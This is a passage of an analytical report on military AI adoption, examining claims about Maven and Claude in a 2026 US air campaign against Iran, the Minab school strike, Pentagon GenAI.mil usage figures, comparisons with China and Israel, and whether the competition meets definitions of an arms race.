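| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | US Central Command | Targets struck |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | The White House, on April 8; Stanley later gave a similar total | Targets struck |
| Up to 5,000 in a day | Manson | Targets that Maven could process with language models |

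The claim about 1,000 targets changed as people repeated it. The Washington Post's original story, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran*, opens by saying that the military struck 1,000 targets with help from Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites that story for the claim that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. The Brennan Center mentions only hundreds of AI recommendations. If the lower number is right, much of the first day's target list did not come from AI.

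Most of the target list may have existed before the war. The United States had kept plans and targets for a conflict with Iran for decades, and the IDF said that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the attack. Maven might have checked targets on such a list, ranked them or assigned weapons to them without having found them.

Kane and Chaudhry also describe the second figure, 13,000 targets, as "total strikes", but attacking one target can take several strikes. By March 11, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or nearly 1.8 per target. The American ratio isn't public, so 13,000 targets could mean considerably more than 13,000 strikes.

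GZERO Media (2026) quotes Manson's estimate that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 afterwards. American forces actually hit far fewer in Iran, averaging about 340 a day over the 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

The total number of targets Maven proposed and the number of those that commanders approved remain secret. A former senior defence official told the Post that people nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and usually a three-star commander approves them. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Without the numbers of proposals and rejections, outsiders cannot tell how much that review changed the target lists. Manson warns that the work leading up to a commander's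 decision now moves so fast that officers are losing the ability to cross-check it.

### Was it really twice as fast as 2003?

Cooper claims that the attack was nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which Kane and Chaudhry change to "more than" double. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The tenfold claim conflicts with the other two, because if American forces hit even half as many targets in 2003, they could already hit far more than a tenth of the 2026 figure without Maven.

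Even an exact ratio would be weak evidence of AI's effect. The 2003 campaign supported a ground invasion whose commanders expected to occupy the country, which gave them reasons to leave bridges and power stations standing. Epic Fury was an air and missile campaign against a different country, with newer weapons that let one aircraft hit more separate targets in a flight. Planners also had two more decades to build their target lists. Any of these differences could have raised the number of targets struck in a day without new software.

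A better comparison is the number of people needed to produce the same output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is the strongest public evidence that Maven saves labour. But in the exercises no real enemy was trying to deceive them or jam their systems, and the count probably leaves out many of the people who built the software and its databases.

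### How closely did Israel and the United States work together?

Most of what is public about Israel's part comes from a Washington Post report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). According to the report, the U.S. and Israeli militaries both used AI to process intelligence and find possible targets. Many of the locations on their lists came from Israeli intelligence, as one Israeli and one American familiar with the planning confirmed.

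Five anonymous sources also told the Post that Israel was using Palantir's Maven, as the Americans were. The Post could not establish how far the two militaries used it for joint operations, or whether the main system was the American version, which includes Claude. The Post did not report whether Israel also used the tools it had developed for Gaza. The INSS paper that recommends integrating the two countries' operational AI systems examines only the American use of AI in the war. Its recommendation suggests that the systems were not fully integrated.

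Shared intelligence can still spread mistakes between armies with separate software. If an Israeli analyst wrongly labels a warehouse as a drone factory and the label enters an American database, an American officer may see a well-documented target and never learn that the label was one person's guess. No public evidence shows that this happened in Iran. Armies that share a list of targets don't necessarily decide together what to strike. Israeli officials said the Americans had not checked or discussed the target of the war's most notorious strike with the IDF beforehand.

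### The school in Minab

That strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab on the first morning of the war. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died. A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a fence had separated the two by 2016 and someone later painted a sports field on the asphalt. A Reuters investigation described in Air Force Times found that the school had its own website. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

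Officials told the New York Times in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. The investigators considered whether AI was to blame, but officials said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably ordinary human error.

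The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab strike by late October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Cooper told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

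The UN mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its experts found that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This fits the explanation that the target data was old, since a missile can work correctly and still hit a building that was wrongly chosen. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already said that the US military "clearly" did not take all feasible precautions. Neither the mission's legal conclusion nor Human Rights Watch's establishes whether software helped put the school on the target list.

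### Old data, ignored warnings and a software recommendation

The evidence for outdated data is strong, but it does not explain why nobody caught the mistake. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, investigators found that others missed the analyst's note and that the relevant computer systems were not connected.

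Officials may also have skipped a later check. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people overrode the software's warnings, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

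Albergotti's sources also blame human analysts. Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the last day or two before a strike, and they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A comparison might well have revealed the new walls and the separate entrance, so using more AI in this review could have saved the school.

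Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. If so, AI did play a part in the strike. But Maven could have taken a false label from the database and ranked the building accordingly, passing on an error that people had made long before. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list.

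On present evidence, a person or agency failed to update a record, and others failed to check it. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude picked out the school or that Maven introduced the mistake. Similar errors happened before either system existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people.

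The campaign's pace is harder to dismiss as a cause. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been reviewed again because of the operation's speed and scale. Maven helps make such speed possible, but commanders decided how many targets to hit on the first day, and they could have used the time it saved to recheck each one.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes to the platform, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry stays until a person changes it.

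The UN mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, where it says 22 civilians died. Central Command denies responsibility. No public evidence links AI to the choice of that target.

Critics have blamed AI for other damage to civilian sites in Iran, but their case rests mostly on the number and speed of the strikes. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. An error rate of 1% would produce 130 mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 targets, whether software or human analysts had drawn up the list. Nobody has published the actual error rate.

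### Did AI change the war or only its pace?

Stanley told Congress that the question "is not whether it works", only how to extend it to three million users. Supporters argue that speed affected the fighting. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, and American officials believe that quickly hitting targets again kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. The reasoning is plausible for mobile missile launchers. If a crew fires and drives off within half an hour, an army that needs two hours to approve a strike will miss the launcher.

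The argument is less persuasive for fixed targets. The 13,000 targets included 1,450 industrial sites, which do not move. According to Albergotti, AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets and does less for fixed ones it has already identified. Supporters would have a much stronger case if they could say how many launchers American forces destroyed only because Maven found them in time. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran but said peak use of Maven's language models reached about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in a day. That figure measures how much text the models handled, and some of that text may have been unrelated to targets.

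Sceptics don't deny that the work went faster. Manson says that the first day's 1,000 targets don't "have to be because of AI", though her reporting confirms that the military used Maven. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Post that anyone who expects AI to solve the fog and friction of war "is lying to you". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become routine, armies may give up human consideration for speed.

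The supply of weapons may also have limited the campaign. Stanley said in September that the war showed the Pentagon had to get better at matching its plans to the weapons it would have in stock over a 90-day period, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A military that can process 5,000 targets in a day but strikes a few hundred gains little from finding more, unless the software also helps it choose which ones justify using a missile.

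## How fast is each military adopting AI, and how can anyone tell?

The United States publishes enough figures to show that its forces are adopting AI quickly, at least in office work and at the headquarters that plan strikes. Israel used AI for targeting in war earlier, but says almost nothing about how many of its military personnel use it. For China, outsiders can count little beyond what the PLA asks companies to supply.

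Comparing how fast militaries adopt AI is hard partly because people use "adoption" to mean different things. Suppose a defence minister announces in January that brigades will get new software for managing targets. The ministry signs a contract in March and opens 5,000 accounts in June. By September, 600 people log in each week, mostly to look at the map. One brigade stops keeping its old target list and reassigns half the people who maintained it. The minister can truthfully cite a national programme, a large contract or 5,000 accounts, but only that one brigade has changed how it fights.

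Announcements show what a military intends to do with AI, and purchases show that it has committed money. Accounts show who could use a tool, while regular use suggests that people find it helpful or that their superiors are checking. Changes in how a military fights matter most in a war, but they are the hardest to count, so officials usually quote the other figures. Hegseth's January memo gives them another reason to do so, because it ties a system's funding partly to how much people use it.

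The apparent speed of adoption can depend greatly on the measure used. During the Iran war, unclassified use of Maven rose 38 percent from one month to the next and classified use rose 89 percent, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Peak daily token use rose 4,425 percent. Token use probably grew so much faster because a language model may read thousands of reports to answer one question, and software agents can keep working after their users log off.

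### GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users

GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Chief Digital and AI Office announced it in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Hegseth emailed the workforce inviting them to try it, Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

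The GenAI.mil portal had 1.1 million unique users within two months, an official told DefenseScoop. The total reached 1.5 million by mid-June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and almost 1.7 million by July 2, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Growth then seemed to stop. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, still put the total at 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

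The total includes anyone who has ever used the portal, so it can't fall when people stop using it. Mazol estimated that about 500,000 people use it "pretty much every day". That is about 29 percent of those who have tried it and 17 percent of all personnel, which is still a lot for a tool less than a year old.

Other published figures don't fit these. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June total as "daily users", which would be three times Mazol's later estimate. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites another official for its figure, two days after Mazol spoke. That weekly figure is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal, so one of the two September figures must have been out of date or counted something different. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since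 it matches the one from early July, before the portal added two popular chatbots.

Growth rates are even less informative. The Pentagon reported a 1,775 percent increase in users, from 80,000 to 1.5 million. But Rogelberg (2026) points out in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that 1.5 million is only about 43 percent of the department's roughly 3.5 million employees. If the workforce is 3 million, as Mazol said, the share is 50 percent.

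Much of this use is paperwork. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that the software could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used it to write what the team considered its best report in five years. Rogelberg notes that nobody has shown the work to be any good. Even if it is, saving time on reports to Congress is very different from changing how a brigade fights. The Pentagon has also set up a task force to get the portal into military units. It is "streamlining workflows" in the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). That phrase could refer to anything from processing leave forms to drafting battle plans.

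### Maven spreads beyond the headquarters

Maven is a better guide to military use, because its main purpose is to help plan and direct operations. In Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and he linked the rise to the Iran war. These figures don't show how often people use Maven, or whether they use it to pick targets or to check on fuel deliveries.

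The number will probably rise again. Since October 1, authorised personnel at every level of the Marine Corps commands covered by a new licence have been able to get accounts, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. The Corps still has to train people and persuade them to change their habits. In 2025 the Pentagon also raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, but this is the most it may spend and doesn't show how much it has spent.

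A more telling sign is that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as Stanley told Defense One. Staff who have given up their old software depend on Maven and have had to rearrange their work around it. The replacement of these systems and the exercises in which about 20 people matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 are the best public evidence that AI has changed how American headquarters operate, though nobody has published similar results for most units.

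The war also gave an example of how quickly developers can meet a need. Technical experts sat beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps, according to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Prototypes are only first versions, so a more useful figure would be how many of the apps staff still use a year later.

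A shortage of computing power may now be limiting use more than reluctance is. Mazol said the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and needs its own secure ones, which are very expensive. The department has asked Congress to fund them through a programme called AI Arsenal. If usage levels off next year, that shortage could be the reason.

### Eight vendors, and seven months for ChatGPT

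On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its secret and most highly classified networks. The eight are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. Until that announcement, Anthropic had been the only frontier AI vendor authorised at the highest level, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

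The rise from one company to eight doesn't mean an eightfold increase in AI, because several of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Some had not yet finished their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates for when the models would be available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The list also doesn't show how many models an intelligence analyst could use on May 2.

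GenAI.mil provides a better test of speed, because both the promises and the launches have dates. On December 22, 2025, the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok as early as the start of 2026 (Chu (2025), *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*). OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT was coming too (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026)). In June, officials expected ChatGPT in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel (2026), *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). Both arrived on August 31 (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was 252 days after the Grok announcement and 203 days after the ChatGPT one. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, until its dispute with Anthropic.

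Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service runs from a model's public release. These delays run from the announcement of a partnership, so they don't prove that anyone missed the target. If the version of ChatGPT that went live on August 31 had been publicly released on August 10, it would have met the target even though staff had waited almost seven months for ChatGPT. Bringing in a new supplier also takes longer than updating a model from a supplier whose systems the Pentagon has already approved.

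Still, the delays suggest that ordinary procedure takes far longer than 30 days. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the services routinely need three to six months or more to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need a further assessment before soldiers can use the same program in the field. Some of the wait may have been worthwhile. ChatGPT arrived "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), and a measure that counts only days would treat that testing as delay with no benefit.

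The Pentagon promised first demonstrations of its seven Pace-Setting Projects by July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed that deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status. They think the demonstrations should have shown whether the new approach, in which small teams compete and improve their tools quickly, worked better than central planning. GenAI.mil is one of the seven and exists, so the missed deadline doesn't mean that all the projects failed. But the more military ones, such as Agent Network and Swarm Forge, have no public results.

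### What to count in China and Israel

Neither China nor Israel publishes user numbers, so the closest substitutes are delivery times, the number of units with the equipment, and the time it takes to turn a battlefield need into a working tool.

In many of its AI tenders from 2023 and 2024, the PLA asked for delivery in three to six months, about as long as an American service takes just to authorise a program. But this is only the time the PLA requested, and it excludes any security approval or training after delivery. Nobody outside China knows how often suppliers were late or how many units received anything. The PLA also hasn't fought a recent war that would show how quickly it meets battlefield needs.

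The Gospel is the clearest example of how fast Israel adopts military AI. The IDF first used it about two years after the government announced its target directorate in 2019. The need was older, so the time from need to first use was probably longer. Israel's newer radio transcription tool changes how a brigade commander works, but the IDF hasn't published how many brigades have it or how long it took to build.

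| Measure | United States | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest major announcement | Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by October 2027 | An "intelligent military system", with no date | A branch for AI and unmanned systems, due by early December 2026 |
| Purchases | Maven contract worth up to nearly $1.3 billion | More than 9,000 AI-related tenders in 2023–24; total value unknown | Total unknown |
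| People with access | 3 million for GenAI.mil | Unknown | Unknown |
| Regular users | About 500,000 on GenAI.mil; unknown for Maven | Unknown | Unknown |
| Units equipped | Maven in every combatant command; lower levels unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time from need to fielded tool | Unknown; dozens of prototypes during the Iran war | Unknown | About two years for the Gospel; otherwise unknown |
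| Changed way of fighting | Far smaller targeting staffs in exercises; heavy use in Iran | No public evidence from combat | AI in routine targeting in Gaza, with its extent in dispute |

The blanks in the table may make the United States look further ahead than it is, because militaries that disclose more about their use of AI score better. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) said the Iran war stood out partly because the United States had used AI more openly than Israel had in Gaza and Lebanon.

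### Why 429 targets a day doesn't beat 342

Strike rates seem to offer a way to compare the Israeli and American militaries despite the secrecy, because both announced their totals. The IDF reported 15,000 targets in 35 days in Gaza, or about 429 a day, and the US military reported 13,000 in 38 days in Iran, or about 342 a day. These rates suggest that Israel's targeting was 25 percent faster.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Gaza is about 40 kilometres long and begins at Israel's border, so an aircraft could attack, land, rearm and return several times a day. American crews had to fly much farther, over a country with air defences, and many of their targets were large military sites. According to Klare, the American targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. In Gaza a target could be a single flat. Both forces also began with target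 lists from before the war.

Israel's own record in Iran shows how much these differences matter. By March 11, 12 days into that war, the IDF had struck 3,400 targets, or about 283 a day. That daily rate was a third lower than in Gaza in 2023. The distance, the enemy and the kind of target had changed, so the lower rate is not evidence that Israel's AI had become worse.

A strike count also can't show which software contributed. In June the Justice Department defended the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. In its filing, the department linked Grok to strikes on Iran. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* puts the number at 2,000. The government wanted the court to see Grok as vital to national security, so it had a strong incentive to interpret "helped" broadly.

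A fair comparison would hold the task constant. Two headquarters, only one of them using AI, might receive the same 500 reports, some of them false. Observers would record how many people each headquarters needed, how long it took, how many real targets it found and how many mistakes it made. Armies may run such trials in secret, but no government has published one comparing its software with another country's.

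### Does money or organisation decide who gains?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some militaries gain more than others from the same invention. He argues that adopting a new way of fighting requires both money and organisational change.

The financial cost of adoption depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes it. Adoption also disrupts the organisation, which may have to retrain people, change who gets promoted and break up units that no longer have a purpose. Horowitz expects armed forces to cope better with this disruption if they define their main task broadly, spend more on experiments and are relatively young organisations, since older ones contain more people who can block a change.

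Aircraft carriers were expensive, and they also required navies to reorganise, with admirals who had built their careers on battleships giving way to pilots. Few navies managed it, and the United States has kept its lead for decades. Suicide bombing required very little money, but militant groups had to change how they recruited and operated. Several older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it. Rich states should therefore gain most from inventions whose main barrier is money, but a smaller, more flexible force can overtake them when the main barrier is organisational. An invention that is cheap and requires little reorganisation spreads to everyone and gives nobody a lasting advantage.

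Military AI doesn't fall into just one of these categories. Companies pay most of the cost of developing a frontier model and spread it over many customers, so an army can rent one for far less than it would cost to build. The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and xAI, for example, were worth up to $200 million each (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A chatbot that drafts reports also requires little reorganisation, so on Horowitz's theory such tools should spread almost everywhere and change the balance of power very little. But a headquarters gets the full benefit of software like Maven only if it changes who finds, checks and approves targets. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first.

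Israel fits the theory best. It has much less money than the other two, but it is small, its reservists move between the army and technology companies, and it put AI into its targeting early. It set up its target directorate before it used the Gospel in war, which is the order Horowitz would expect. But the IDF formed Bina, which gathers most of its AI units, only after two years of fighting. Israel also had enemies on its borders and an urgent need for targets, which could explain its speed just as well as flexibility does.

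The United States spends heavily on experiments, but its military is old and divided. Courtney's example is a program that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results. A bigger budget wouldn't remove that obstacle. The spread of Maven is counterevidence, since a large bureaucracy did replace several old systems with one.

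The theory predicts that China will buy plenty of AI but absorb it slowly. The PLA punishes mistakes, scripts many of its exercises and divides authority between commanders and political commissars, all of which should make it harder to experiment. The tenders are consistent with plenty of buying, but outsiders can't check whether absorption is slow without data on how the PLA uses what it buys.

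Three countries are too few for a real test, and it is easy to call an army flexible after seeing it succeed. AI also changes faster than the inventions Horowitz studied. Navies had about two decades between the world wars to work out what aircraft carriers were for, whereas a headquarters that reorganises around one language model may be using a rather different one a few months later.

A better test would compare the American military's combatant commands. They all now have Maven, so their software is broadly the same, but their staffs differ in how much they have changed their work to suit it. If the theory is right, the commands that reorganised most should have gained most in speed and accuracy, whatever their budgets. The Pentagon could make that comparison with records it already holds, but it hasn't published one.

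## Are the three militaries racing one another?

Political scientists reserve the term "arms race" for rivals who build up unusually fast in response to each other. A military that adopts AI quickly to catch up with civilian offices, or to prepare for a war it already expects, isn't racing anybody. Only the American side of the rivalry with China comes close to meeting the definition of an arms race, and mostly in money the Pentagon has requested but not received. The United States and Israel aren't racing each other. Israel is fighting Iran, and AI is only one of the weapons in that conflict.

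### What counts as an arms race

The political scientist Michael Wallace set out a strict definition of an arms race in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies it to AI. Two or more states must increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and the pressure must come from their rivalry rather than domestic causes. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and heavily interdependent foreign and defence policies. By this definition, two neighbours that each spend 15 percent more because a third country has attacked them both aren't racing each other.

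Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for a rapid build-up. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

### When protection looks like a threat

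States can race one another even if none of them wants to attack. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) attributes this to the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary warned that it could allow the German army to conquer Britain.

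According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and are tempted to strike first | A security dilemma, but states may still find levels of arms that suit them all |
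| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | "Doubly stable" |

A line of forts can't cross a border, so a state that sees its neighbour building only forts need not fear invasion. If it later sees heavy mobile artillery, it has time to prepare, and the two governments could also agree to ban such guns. None of this works when the same weapons serve both attack and defence, because a peaceful state then looks much like an aggressor and a cautious government has to plan for the worst.

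AI software fits that description well. A program that recognises ships in satellite images can help Taiwan's defenders find an invasion fleet, or help the invader find the defenders. Foreign analysts can photograph a fort, but they can't see what a program is designed to detect, and an update could change its target overnight. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, that governments can count each other's tanks but have no easy way, short of fighting, to learn whose drone-swarming algorithm is better.

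It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. In Ukraine, drones make it hard to gather troops for an assault unnoticed, which helps the defender. But software that finds hidden weapons quickly could give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

The dilemma is sharpest where nuclear weapons are involved. Between nuclear powers, Jervis counts as offensive anything that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, even if its owner wants it for protection. His example is anti-submarine warfare, which can keep shipping lanes open but can also put missile submarines at risk. China's DF-26 missile poses a similar problem, because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States used software to find DF-26 launchers in order to protect ships and bases, the same software would help it find part of China's nuclear force. It is therefore reasonable for Chinese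 researchers to fear that AI will expose their country's missiles, whatever the Pentagon intends.

### Looking for a decision behind the words

Talk of a race is easy to find. It is much harder to find a decision that one military made because of another's AI.

In his January memo for the Department of War, Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race", and orders and deadlines followed. But he names no rival country, and he describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. His deadline for new models is 30 days from the day a company releases one, so it would stay the same even if China stopped all its military AI work.

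Replicator, an older programme, is better evidence of a reaction to China. The Pentagon started it under President Biden to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for use in the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) has since absorbed it. The Pentagon had China in mind, but it was responding more to the size and location of China's forces than to their AI.

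The August 2026 articles in *China Military Science* appeared after American forces had used AI against Iran. The Ukrainian summary by the journalist Сизов links the two, but gives no evidence that the PLA authors were responding to the war. 川观新闻's *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？* ("Deeply used in the US-Iran conflict, is AI changing war?") calls the war the first in which anyone used large AI models at the centre of command. 川观新闻 is a provincial Party outlet, so the article shows what Chinese readers were told about the war, not what the PLA decided.

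Xi called for more unmanned and intelligent technology five months after the bombing began, but Lim's counts of *PLA Daily* articles show that Chinese interest in it is much older. The tenders of 2023 and 2024 are stronger evidence that China was reacting to a rival. In them the PLA asked for AI that could detect submarines, an area of American strength, although this was a response to American submarines rather than to American AI.

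In Israel, Hadas Lorber's March 2026 INSS paper cites "the global acceleration of the AI arms race" as a reason to work more closely with the United States. Lorber wants Israel to follow the Pentagon's broader approach as well as develop separate AI tools. The IDF formed Bina, its AI division, in December 2025, before the paper and Hegseth's memo. Its new branch for AI and unmanned systems came later, but Zamir, the chief of staff, gave a different reason for the changes. In a November speech reported in The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*, he pointed to one of the fastest shifts on the battlefield in military history.

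Zamir sounded more worried about rivals on December 2, when he warned that AI was "allowing our enemies to narrow technology gaps" that Israel had taken decades to open, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. But he had already announced the new branches, so he was explaining or defending those decisions. He may have had the same fear when he made them. The published account of the speech mentions no enemy system that had narrowed the gap.

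### Scharre's objection, five years on

Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, accepts that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and closely linked policies. In 2021 he objected to calling their competition an arms race mainly because military spending on AI was too low. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. In October 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1 percent, which he considered too small to make AI a priority, let alone an arms race.

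Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that an army using it to process payroll is not better armed as a result. He still considers the competition dangerous, but thinks "security dilemma" describes it better than "arms race".

Six months after that interview, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times what the group had received the year before. That is 3.6 percent of a $1.5 trillion total request, which DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts at 42 percent above the current budget. An increase that large would far exceed Wallace's threshold, even after inflation. Drones built for combat also count as arms, though a chatbot for office work may not.

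Congress may never approve most of the money, however. Only $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Leading Republican appropriators have said that another such bill is not an option. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion and warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash". If DAWG received only the $1 billion, its budget would still more than quadruple, but it would be about 0.1 percent of the recommended total. The committee does want to add money for drones outside DAWG.

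The old and new percentages also measure different things. Bloomberg Government looked for AI research across the whole department, while DAWG's request covers drones and logistics as well as software. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that AI's share of the budget would grow fivefold.

Wallace's definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides. Beijing announced a 7.2 percent rise in defence spending in each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above his normal range but below his threshold. Outside analysts believe the official budget omits substantial spending, and China publishes no figure for military AI. On a strict reading, Scharre is still right that the competition is not an arms race, but his case was much stronger in 2021, when the Pentagon was not requesting sums this large.

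### Other reasons to hurry

The war in Ukraine explains much of the spending on drones. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said when presenting the request that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Senate committee complains that American forces have been slow to apply the lessons of recent wars, though it also names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats. The PLA is studying Ukraine too. Two militaries that learn from the same war may buy similar drones at the same time without watching each other, and to an outsider they can appear to be reacting to each other.

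Commercial progress best explains the spread of language models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, all armed forces had to decide at the same time what to do about it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that profit drives innovation in AI. Companies also react to each other quickly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with a similar one four months later. The PLA then sought DeepSeek's models, a better product that had come from competition between companies rather than between militaries.

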